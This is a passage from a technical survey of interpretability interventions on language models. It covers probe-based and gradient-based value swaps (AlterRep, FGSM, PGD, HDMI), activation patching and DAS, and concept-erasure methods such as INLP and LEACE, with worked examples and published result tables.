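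A gate is useful only if it does better than steering everything more gently. To test this, Sadeghi and Becker calculated the effect of ungated steering at a strength that lost as many correct answers as the probe gate did. Ungated steering would convert 24.9% of uncertain errors in Llama, 12.2% in Qwen and 15.0% in Gemma. The probe gate converted more in all three models, and twice as many in Qwen. The advantage in Qwen is uncertain, though, because the gate lost only four correct answers out of 472 there.

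These results support using a gate, but they don't show that the gate has to be a trained probe. The entropy gate needs no classifier or access to hidden states, although setting its threshold still requires questions with known answers.

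## Swapping an attribute's value: probe boundaries, output gradients and transplanted states

LiSeCo and MERA move a hidden state just far enough to bring a probe's score to a chosen limit. A value swap instead replaces the attribute's value, for example singular with plural. Researchers mostly use swaps to explain models.

Papers often call the result a counterfactual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that most such claims are about interventions. The experiments show what happens when researchers set a hidden state to a new value, which requires fewer assumptions than inferring what the same run would have produced had that state been different.

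### Reflecting a state across a probe's boundary

AlterRep reflects a hidden state across the boundary of a linear probe. Suppose a probe for subject number has the unit-length weight vector $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no constant term, and a positive score means singular. The hidden state $h = (2, 1)$ scores $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ is $2w = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting this part once gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, which scores 0 and so lies on the boundary between singular and plural. Subtracting it again gives $(-0.4, -2.2)$, which scores −2. The state is now as far from the boundary on the plural side as it was on the singular side, and the part perpendicular to $w$ is unchanged.

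Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced the method with eight probes instead of one. They trained them with INLP, an erasure method that fits one probe after another, so that each picks up what the earlier ones missed. The eight directions are at right angles to each other. With $h_\perp$ for the hidden state without its components along these directions, the two possible edits are

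$$h_{\text{singular}} = h_\perp + \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i, \qquad h_{\text{plural}} = h_\perp - \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i$$

If $\alpha = 1$, the edit reflects every component that has the wrong sign and leaves the others unchanged. A larger $\alpha$ moves the state further. In the example, $\alpha = 4$ gives $(-4, -7)$, with a score of −8. The size of the move also depends on where the state starts, so a state close to the boundary hardly moves.

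Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it predicts a verb. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause, so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses these boundaries, changing the hidden state at the gap to encode "inside the clause" should make it more likely to choose "are", which agrees with "officers". The probes were trained only on past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so they were unlikely to pick up verb number.

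Before the edit, the average probability of the wrong verb in BERT-base was 8%. Swapping the state to "inside" raised it by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. Pushing it towards "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered it by up to 16 points. Edits along random directions had very small effects that didn't fit the predictions. The edit also made no significant difference where it grammatically shouldn't, for example when both nouns had the same number. Probes could read clause boundaries accurately at every layer, but only swaps in the middle layers had the predicted effect.

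### Attacking a nonlinear probe

If a model encodes an attribute in a curved or scattered way, no single plane separates its values well. Researchers can then train a small neural network as the probe and follow its gradient to edit the representation. These methods come from research on fooling classifiers with small changes to their inputs.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. With $\mathcal{L}(h, z')$ for the probe's cross-entropy loss when the correct label is the new value $z'$, the edit is

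$$h' = h - \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h, z')\big)$$

Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the probe's confidence in $z'$. For the linear probe above with $\epsilon = 2$, this moves $(2, 1)$ to $(0, -1)$, which scores −0.8. Both coordinates move by 2, even though the second has the larger weight.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

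$$h_{t+1} = \text{clip}_\epsilon\Big(h_t - \eta\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h_t, z')\big)\Big)$$

The clipping keeps every coordinate within $\epsilon$ of its original value. PGD can follow a curved boundary that FGSM would overshoot or miss.

### Measuring a swap with separate probes

As with RAPTOR, the probe that guides an edit is an unreliable measure of whether the edit worked. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) therefore check each edit with validation probes. They train these probes only on unedited states, using separate data chosen so that the target attribute and the other attribute are independent.

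They measure the distance between two sets of probabilities by total variation, $\delta(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$. Let $\hat P_Z$ be the validation probe's probabilities for the target attribute after the edit, and $P_Z^*$ the ideal ones, which for a swap put probability 1 on the new value. Completeness is

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat P_Z, P_Z^*)$$

An ideal erasure makes the $k$ possible values equally likely. No distribution is further than $(k-1)/k$ from this uniform one, so $\delta$ is multiplied by $k/(k-1)$ so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1.

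Selectivity compares the probabilities for another attribute $E$ before and after the edit:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_E, P_E)}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(1 - \min P_E,\; \max P_E\big)$$

where $m$ is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

Suppose that after a swap to plural, the validation probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is $C = 0.9$. For another noun in the sentence, the edit shifts the probabilities of singular and plural from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each. The distance is 0.2 and $m$ is 0.7, so selectivity is $S \approx 0.71$ and reliability is $R \approx 0.80$. If the probe assigned "singular" a probability of 0.95 before the edit, doing nothing would be perfectly selective, but completeness would be 0.05 and reliability only about 0.10.

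### Reflection against gradient attacks

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT by editing the hidden state at the gap in Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target attribute was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other attribute was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"), which shouldn't affect the verb. AutoAttack combines several gradient attacks, and INLP and RLACE are erasure methods based on linear probes. The table shows results for the final layer, with each method at the strength where it was most reliable.

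| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swap, linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swap, nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Swap, nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Swap, nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient attacks changed subject number fairly well but did much more damage to the other noun's number. At FGSM's best setting, $\epsilon = 0.112$, each of the 768 coordinates moves by about a tenth at most, but the whole state can move by as much as 3.1. Many of the coordinates probably have little to do with subject number. PGD changed subject number less completely than FGSM, a cruder method, possibly because PGD's repeated steps exploit quirks of one probe that the validation probe doesn't share.

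AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so the large gap between them comes from how they use the probes' directions. But the comparison may be unfair to erasure. The validation probe was trained on plural subjects but not on numberless ones, because English has no sentences with a numberless subject. Canby and colleagues suggest that erased states may be unfamiliar to the probe, which would make its outputs unpredictable.

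The gradient attacks were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the best balance of completeness and selectivity anywhere in the model. These results suggest that BERT encodes subject number less linearly in its earlier layers. The main validation probes were nonlinear networks like the ones the attacks used, which might have favoured the attacks. However, the methods ranked in the same order at each layer when the validation probes were linear.

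More reliable edits generally changed BERT's behaviour more. Without an edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most strengths. General damage to the hidden state would have lowered accuracy only to about 50%, so the edits must have made BERT consistently choose the verb form for the other grammatical number. The gradient attacks lowered accuracy as much only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were almost perfectly complete but much less selective. The effect on behaviour therefore followed completeness more closely than overall reliability.

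### Following the gradient of the model's own output

All of these swaps depend on a probe, whose boundary may differ from the one the model effectively uses. HDMI, the probe-free method of Khorasani and colleagues, instead uses gradient ascent to raise the logit of a target word $\tau$ ("are") relative to that of a source word $\sigma$ ("is"):

$$m(h) = \text{logit}_\tau(h) - \text{logit}_\sigma(h), \qquad h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \alpha\, \nabla m\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

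In an earlier layer, the gradient passes through all the layers above, so the direction can differ from sentence to sentence. At the last layer, the gradient is simply the difference between the two words' token vectors, $u_\tau - u_\sigma$, and never changes. After $K$ steps,

$$h^{(K)} = h + \alpha K (u_\tau - u_\sigma), \qquad m\big(h^{(K)}\big) = m(h) + \alpha K \lVert u_\tau - u_\sigma \rVert^2$$

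Khorasani and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $K = 30$. If $u_\tau - u_\sigma$ had length 1, the margin would rise by 30, which would multiply the odds of "are" against "is" by about ten trillion.

Provably, no other push of the same length raises the margin more. Raising only the target's logit can shrink the margin. For example, if the source's token vector were twice the target's, any push that raised the target's logit would raise the source's twice as much. On Llama-3-8B, dropping the source word from the objective lowered completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 and left selectivity at 0.81. The method can also use sets of words, such as "are" and "were" against "is" and "was".

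### HDMI's scores

Khorasani and colleagues compared HDMI with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD at the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They used the same Wikipedia sentences as Canby and colleagues, and grammatical tasks from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024). This benchmark is built from pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and call for different next words, such as "John walked because" (he) and "Jane walked because" (she). The table gives reliability scores.

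| Task | Llama: HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD | Pythia: HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Subject-verb agreement, CausalGym | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| "Himself" or "themselves" | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Subordinate clauses | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
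| Clefts ("What he did was…") | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Gap after "who" | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

(For PGD on Wikipedia sentences with Pythia, another table in the paper repeats the Llama score of 0.47.)

HDMI outperformed the other methods on agreement in both models. It fell behind mainly in Llama, on sentences where "who" leaves a gap later in the sentence, as in "I know who the uncle grabbed food in front of". On those sentences, its completeness was perfect but its selectivity was only 0.47. On a related task, AlterRep beat HDMI in Llama, and both gradient attacks slightly beat it in Pythia.

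Part of HDMI's lead in Pythia comes from weak probes. On some tasks, the probe that guided the other methods was only about 70% accurate, compared with more than 90% elsewhere, and the resulting edits were unstable. Khorasani and colleagues trained these probes on more data, which helped, but several scores still look like the result of a flawed set-up. On four of the Pythia tasks, AlterRep's completeness was exactly 0.50. The two values are equally common in these tasks, so a validation probe that assigned the same value to every edited state would produce this score. Khorasani and colleagues also tried only three values of $\epsilon$ (0.5, 1 and 10) when tuning the attacks, while Canby and colleagues tried 29.

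Selectivity is hard to interpret on several CausalGym tasks, where the other attribute was the kind of preposition that occurred most recently. In the task that includes "John walked because", no sentence contains a preposition, so the attribute never varies and every method has a selectivity of 1.00. The Wikipedia sentences are a better test because the second noun is singular in some and plural in others. On these sentences, HDMI was more selective than AlterRep in both models, at 0.81 against 0.65 in Llama and 0.85 against 0.32 in Pythia.

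### When the edit already contains the answer

HDMI's results are weak evidence about whether a model uses subject number, because HDMI is given the words to promote and demote. At the last layer, it directly changes those words' logits. It could make "dog" more likely than "give" in the same way, although no grammatical attribute separates those two words. A probe for subject number, by contrast, is trained without information about which verb should follow. An edit based on that probe could fail to change the verb, so it is more informative when the verb does change.

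Khorasani and colleagues scored the edits with validation probes rather than the model's output, which avoids the most obvious circularity. But when the model is about to write "are", the subject is nearly always plural, so a validation probe for number at the last layer may be detecting the upcoming verb. Pushing along $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$ would then make the probe predict "plural" even if the state contained no separate record of the subject's number.

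For practical control at the last layer, adding a constant to the logit of "are" would be simpler than using HDMI. It would make the word more likely without changing any other logit, whereas adding $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$ to the hidden state changes the logit of every word whose token vector isn't orthogonal to that difference.

HDMI would be more informative in an earlier layer, where its gradient depends on how the rest of the model computes the verb. A convincing test would promote "are" over "is" and then check something the objective didn't include, such as whether the model later refers to the subject as "they". Khorasani and colleagues come close with a text-editing variant that sends gradients back from words several steps ahead. When they changed "his own bag" to "her own bag" in a sentence about a boy, the model began the next sentence with "She". But "her" was already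 in the text by then, so the model could have inferred the new gender from it. The subject remained "the boy" because the gradient had faded before it reached that word.

### Transplanting states from another text

A swap can also take its new value from a text that really has it. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers run the model on a base text and a source text, and copy part of the source's hidden state into the base run. Copying the whole state transfers everything it encodes. To transfer one attribute, they can copy only the component along a direction $a$ of length 1:

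$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(a \cdot h_{\text{source}} - a \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\, a$$

With $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, a base state of $(2, 1)$ scores 2 and a source state of $(-1, -1)$ scores −1.4. The edited state is $(-0.04, -1.72)$, which also scores −1.4. AlterRep would have set the score to −2, even if no plural subject ever produces that value. The interchange needs no strength setting, but it needs a source text for every edit.

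The direction can come from a probe, from a mean difference or from training on the effect of the interchange itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, takes the last route. It starts from a simple program that might describe what the model does. The program predicts how the output should change when one of its variables takes its value from another input. DAS then trains a rotation $R$ of the hidden state so that exchanging the first few rotated coordinates has the predicted effect:

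$$h' = R^\top \big[(I - D)\, R\, h_{\text{base}} + D\, R\, h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $D$ selects the coordinates to exchange. The model's weights stay fixed. The share of exchanges that produce the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. Users of plain DAS have to search by hand for the right number of coordinates, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it.

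In one test, a small network had to judge whether the objects were the same in both of two pairs or in neither. The program first works out whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the results. DAS found coordinates in the first layer that matched both intermediate results with 100% accuracy, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%. In a second test, DAS found what looked like a perfect representation in BERT of whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but further analysis showed that it was almost entirely two separate records of which words were present. A swap can therefore have exactly the predicted effect even when the state encodes something other than the attribute in the program.

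### CausalGym: the same edit with different directions

Arora and colleagues compared methods that all used the one-direction interchange above and differed only in how they chose the direction $a$. DAS used sentences with known answers to find the direction that made the source's next word most likely after the exchange. It is probe-free because it trains no classifier. Each method had 400 training examples and 100 separate test examples per task.

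Their measure is the log odds-ratio. With $y_b$ and $y_s$ for the words that suit the base and source texts, $p$ for the original model and $p'$ for the edited one,

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

An edit that turns odds of 9 to 1 for "is" into 9 to 1 for "are" scores $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$, and an edit with no effect scores 0. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best position in the sentence for each layer, then averaged these scores over layers and over 29 tasks.

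As a control, they also replaced the correct next words with "dog" and "give", retrained DAS on these labels, and subtracted each method's score on this arbitrary task from its score on the real one. They call the result selectivity, though it doesn't measure damage to other attributes. It appears in the table as the corrected effect.

| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Probe | Mean difference | Discriminant | Random | Corrected: DAS | Probe | Mean difference |
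|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Before the correction, DAS had two to three times the effect of the probe. After it, the probe was ahead in every model from 160 million parameters up, and in the largest models the mean difference also beat DAS. (A corrected score can exceed the original because a method's effect on the arbitrary words can be negative.)

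The correction penalises DAS for being able to learn an arbitrary mapping, but that ability doesn't prove that it learned one on the real tasks. Comparing DAS with copying the whole state tests this more directly. In Pythia-14M, copying the source's entire hidden state had an average effect of 1.40, compared with 3.94 for exchanging the single direction that DAS found. A single component can't contain more information about the source than the whole state does, so much of DAS's effect must come from something other than transferring the attribute. The gap was much wider on a task about when "ever" is grammatical, where the model got only 38% of examples right. Copying the whole state had an effect of 0.10 on that task, and DAS had an effect of 5.50. The methods had similar effects on subject-verb agreement with a phrase between the subject and the verb, where the model was 77% accurate. DAS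 scored 3.47, the whole state 3.28, the probe 3.15 and the mean difference 2.85.

### How one direction can outdo the whole state

A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state differs between singular and plural but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate is the same for every text, but changing it would strongly affect later layers. The base state is $(0, 0)$ and the source state is $(2, 0)$. Replacing the whole base state with the source state doesn't change the output. Exchanging only the component along $a = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(1, 1)$, which does change the output, through a coordinate that was identical in both texts. DAS can find such a direction because its training rewards any exchange that produces the intended output.

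Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared natural states with states edited using mean differences, sparse autoencoders and DAS. All three methods moved states away from their natural distribution, which the paper describes as one way an edit can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Combining parts of two natural states is often enough to cause this shift. If the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle.

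Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but if it activates a pathway the model does not normally use, the edit can seem to confirm a false hypothesis about the model. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps edited states closer to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy, so at least some of the shift was not needed for the effect.

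### Why the probe beat the mean difference here

In CausalGym the probe had a larger effect than the mean difference at every model size, the opposite of the result on AxBench. One likely reason is that CausalGym chose the probe's penalty on large weights by its effect on the model's output, while AxBench chose its probe's training settings by how well the probe detected concepts.

On separate tuning examples, the best penalty considerably increased the probes' effects in the three smallest models, from 0.85, 1.77 and 1.72 without a penalty to 1.18, 2.26 and 2.70. The mean difference scored 1.04, 1.80 and 2.12 on the test examples, so it would probably have beaten the unpenalised probe in all three. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions between the best reader and the mean difference often steer well. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which judges probes against DAS on a birth-year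 task in Llama-2-7B, also argues that unpenalised probes favour features that fail under intervention.

In the larger models, Arora and colleagues trained two versions of the probe with different penalties and reported the better one. This gave the probe some advantage, since the mean difference has no such setting to tune. Omitting the penalty can weaken a direction's effect. The discriminant direction, computed without one from only 400 examples, had less than a tenth of the mean difference's effect in most of the models.

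## Erasing an attribute: repeated probes against closed-form removal

Researchers can erase an attribute, rather than change its value, to test whether the model needs it. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing. With BERT, they checked whether each erasure hurt word prediction more than deleting the same number of random directions did. The results can mislead because erasure can leave part of the attribute behind or remove other information with it.

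### Two controls

Besides random deletion, Elazar and colleagues use a control that checks whether the erasure removed anything other than the attribute. They attach the correct label, such as "noun", to each erased hidden state as 32 extra numbers, and retrain only the final step that turns hidden states into words. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the loss; otherwise, the erasure must have removed something else too.

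Syntactic dependencies, the roles that link words to each other, such as subject and object, did badly on this second control. Erasing them lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 12.3%. Supplying the correct labels raised accuracy only to 73.8%. The erasure had removed 738 directions from a hidden state with 768 coordinates, leaving little information of any kind.

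Across six linguistic attributes, a probe's accuracy had practically no correlation with the damage done by erasing the attribute. The damage did correlate with the number of directions deleted, which ranged from 22 for the ends of phrases to 738 for dependencies. Ranking the attributes by directions deleted gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the accuracy the model lost. Some of the apparent differences in the attributes' importance may therefore come from the size of the edit.

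### INLP: train a probe, delete its direction, repeat

For the erasure itself, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe with weights $w$ to predict the attribute.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every hidden state: $h' = h - \dfrac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$.
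3. Train a new probe on the edited states and repeat, until no probe does better than guessing the most common label.

Each round deletes one direction for a yes-or-no attribute. A probe for 41 classes has 41 weight vectors, so each round deletes up to 41 directions.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, because the probe's direction usually differs from the mean difference. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the class means differ by $(1, 0)$ and the best probe has weights $(1, -0.8)$. Deleting the probe's direction leaves only the line along $(0.62, 0.78)$. The class means still lie 0.62 apart on that line, so a new probe can separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.63. A second round deletes this line too, leaving nothing of the hidden state. INLP has then destroyed the second coordinate, even though it held no information about the attribute.

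A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased word vectors with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds of it. A small neural network still reached 85.0% on the edited vectors. INLP is designed to defeat only linear classifiers, but the later layers of a language model are nonlinear and may be able to use the gender information that remains.

### RLACE and mean projection

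*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) replaces the series of probes with a contest. Its method, RLACE, trains a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ against a projection $P$ that deletes a fixed number of directions, often just one. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the contest as

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P} \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\; \theta \cdot P h_n\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. Training alternates between gradient steps that improve the classifier and gradient steps that change $P$ to make the classifier worse. A point halfway between two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the search awkward. RLACE therefore allows blends of projections during training and rounds the result to a true projection at the end. It still relies on a classifier, but it looks for the deletion that leaves even a retrained classifier badly off, whereas INLP deletes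 whatever the current probe happens to use.

Mean projection needs no classifier. It deletes the mean difference:

$$h' = h - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot h}{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}\, \Delta\mu$$

In the two-coordinate example, mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. The classes have the same mean after this single step. With more than two classes, mean projection deletes one direction per class, which is the mean of that class minus the mean of all other examples.

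Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the gender experiments on word vectors. One mean projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less, but INLP scored better on WEAT, a test for stereotyped associations between words. Mean projection is also sensitive to outliers, since a few extreme examples can pull a class mean away from the rest.

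### LEACE: the smallest edit that makes the class means equal

Mean projection equalises the class means, but it is not the gentlest way to do so. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the linear edit that does it with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W \big(h - \mathbb{E}[h]\big)$$

The matrix $W = (\Sigma_h^{1/2})^{+}$ whitens the hidden states, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. The symbol $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works when some directions don't vary. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{hz}$, where $\Sigma_{hz}$ holds the covariance of each coordinate with each class label. LEACE centres and whitens the state, picks out the part that correlates with the labels, converts that part back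 to the original scale and subtracts it.

For two classes, the formula simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mathbb{E}[h])}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\, \Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $w$ is the discriminant direction, the one that best predicts the attribute. LEACE uses it to compute how much to subtract, but subtracts along the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, with the overall mean at zero, LEACE turns $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(0.8h_2, h_2)$. The second coordinate contains no information about the attribute but helps predict the first, so LEACE can keep part of what mean projection would delete. If the classes are equally common, the average squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for mean projection.

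LEACE removes an attribute without training a classifier, and no linear classifier can then recover the attribute from the edited hidden states. Belrose and colleagues prove this for cross-entropy and every other convex loss. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for the class mean. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least as large as the loss at that average score. A classifier therefore can't do better on the real hidden states than it would if each state were replaced by its class mean. LEACE makes all the class means equal, so the classifier can do no better than predict the overall frequency of each class for every example.

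They also prove the converse, that if the class means differ, some linear classifier beats that constant prediction. Deleting a probe's direction generally leaves a difference between the means, so INLP has to repeat the process with new probes.

The guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, but a cut at 0 classifies four of the six values correctly. Training on cross-entropy wouldn't find that cut, because the constant prediction has the lowest loss. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the means, and it doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues note that attempts at nonlinear erasure have so far protected against one kind of classifier but not others.

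"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" compares LEACE with RLACE and INLP by removing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. LEACE reduced a gender classifier to chance by deleting a single dimension. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long to compute, and INLP needed a much larger edit. A classifier for the person's profession, retrained on LEACE's output, was 78.1% accurate, compared with 79.3% before the erasure.

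### The three methods in amnesic probing

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Before editing, BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly. The table gives accuracies as percentages. The last column shows word-prediction accuracy after the researchers added the correct labels and retrained the final step.

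| Erased attribute | Method | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy afterwards | Word prediction | Word prediction, random directions | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies, 41 classes | INLP | 779 | 9.73 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 87.06 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 14.33 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 96.75 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 14.33 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 96.58 |
| Fine parts of speech, 45 classes | INLP | 765 | 10.79 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 92.23 |
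| | Mean projection | 45 | 16.66 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 96.81 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 16.28 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 96.83 |
| Coarse parts of speech, 12 classes | INLP | 240 | 33.91 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 96.56 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 24.06 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 96.80 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 25.87 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 96.79 |

All three methods brought the probe's accuracy close to that of always guessing the most common label, which is 11.44% for dependencies, 13.22% for fine parts of speech and 31.76% for coarse ones. But they differed greatly in what else they removed.

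Erasing dependencies with INLP did less damage than deleting random directions, but both removed too much to show whether BERT uses dependencies to predict words. A hidden state in BERT has 768 coordinates, so deleting 779 random directions removes all of it, and 4.67% is BERT's score with no information from the hidden state. INLP's 779 directions overlapped and left 110 of the 739 independent dimensions in the data, so the random control removed more than INLP did.

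INLP can also lead to different conclusions from one run to the next. For fine parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues deleted 585 directions, which lowered accuracy to 12.3%. Deleting random directions lowered it only to 56.5%, so they concluded that BERT uses the attribute. In the repeat, INLP needed 765 directions, and random deletion lowered accuracy more than INLP did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to random factors such as the probes' starting weights, which affect how many rounds INLP needs.

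Mean projection and LEACE gave clear results for all three attributes. Deleting 41 random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while erasing dependencies lowered it by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. Erasing coarse parts of speech mostly hurt accuracy on function words. Both methods lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" by 68 points and left accuracy on verbs unchanged, whereas INLP also lowered accuracy on nouns by 16 points.

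The results with the correct labels support the same conclusion. Some scores exceed the original 94.12% because retraining itself helps. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining improved even the unerased model by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery would be about 97 or 98%. For dependencies, mean projection and LEACE came within about a point of that, and INLP fell roughly ten points short.

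These results come from single runs on one model, although the pattern was the same when BERT predicted masked words. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues consider mean projection and LEACE about equally good and recommend starting with mean projection, which is simpler. For dependencies, however, mean projection lowered accuracy twice as much as LEACE did, even though a probe performed equally badly after either method. Since both methods equalise the class means, the extra loss is probably a side effect.

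Belrose and colleagues saw a similar difference when they erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models. They fitted the edit one layer at a time because each edit changes the states that reach the next layer. In LLaMA-7B, the loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, while random deletion left it at 0.69. Like mean projection, SAL deletes the class differences without adjusting for correlations. If they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

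LEACE has side effects of its own. In Pythia-12B it raised the loss to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a model that uses only token frequencies. Removing part-of-speech information shouldn't by itself make a model worse than that, so the edit must also have pushed the model into unusual states. LEACE can lengthen hidden states as well as shorten them, and at some layers they grew until the model produced invalid output. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing in some of the SAL edit wherever the total variance would otherwise increase.

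### When deleting one probe direction leaves the attribute readable

Many researchers skip the repeated rounds and delete only the direction of one trained probe. They conclude that the model used the attribute if its accuracy falls, and that it didn't if accuracy holds. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on the edited states to test whether such a deletion removes the attribute.

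In these experiments, Jiang trained transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models, which update a running state instead of using attention. As they read a sequence, the models had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even in the parity task, and how many brackets were still open in the bracket task.

After one direction was deleted, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of 60 runs. In a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion, and in a Mamba model on parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Deleting all the independent directions of a probe with several classes didn't remove the attribute either.

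Jiang explains this with a hidden state that stores the same value twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate without any loss. The model's behavior after the deletion doesn't show whether it needs $y$. It fails if later layers use the first coordinate, even though the attribute is still there. If they use the second, the model works as before, although it may depend on the attribute completely.

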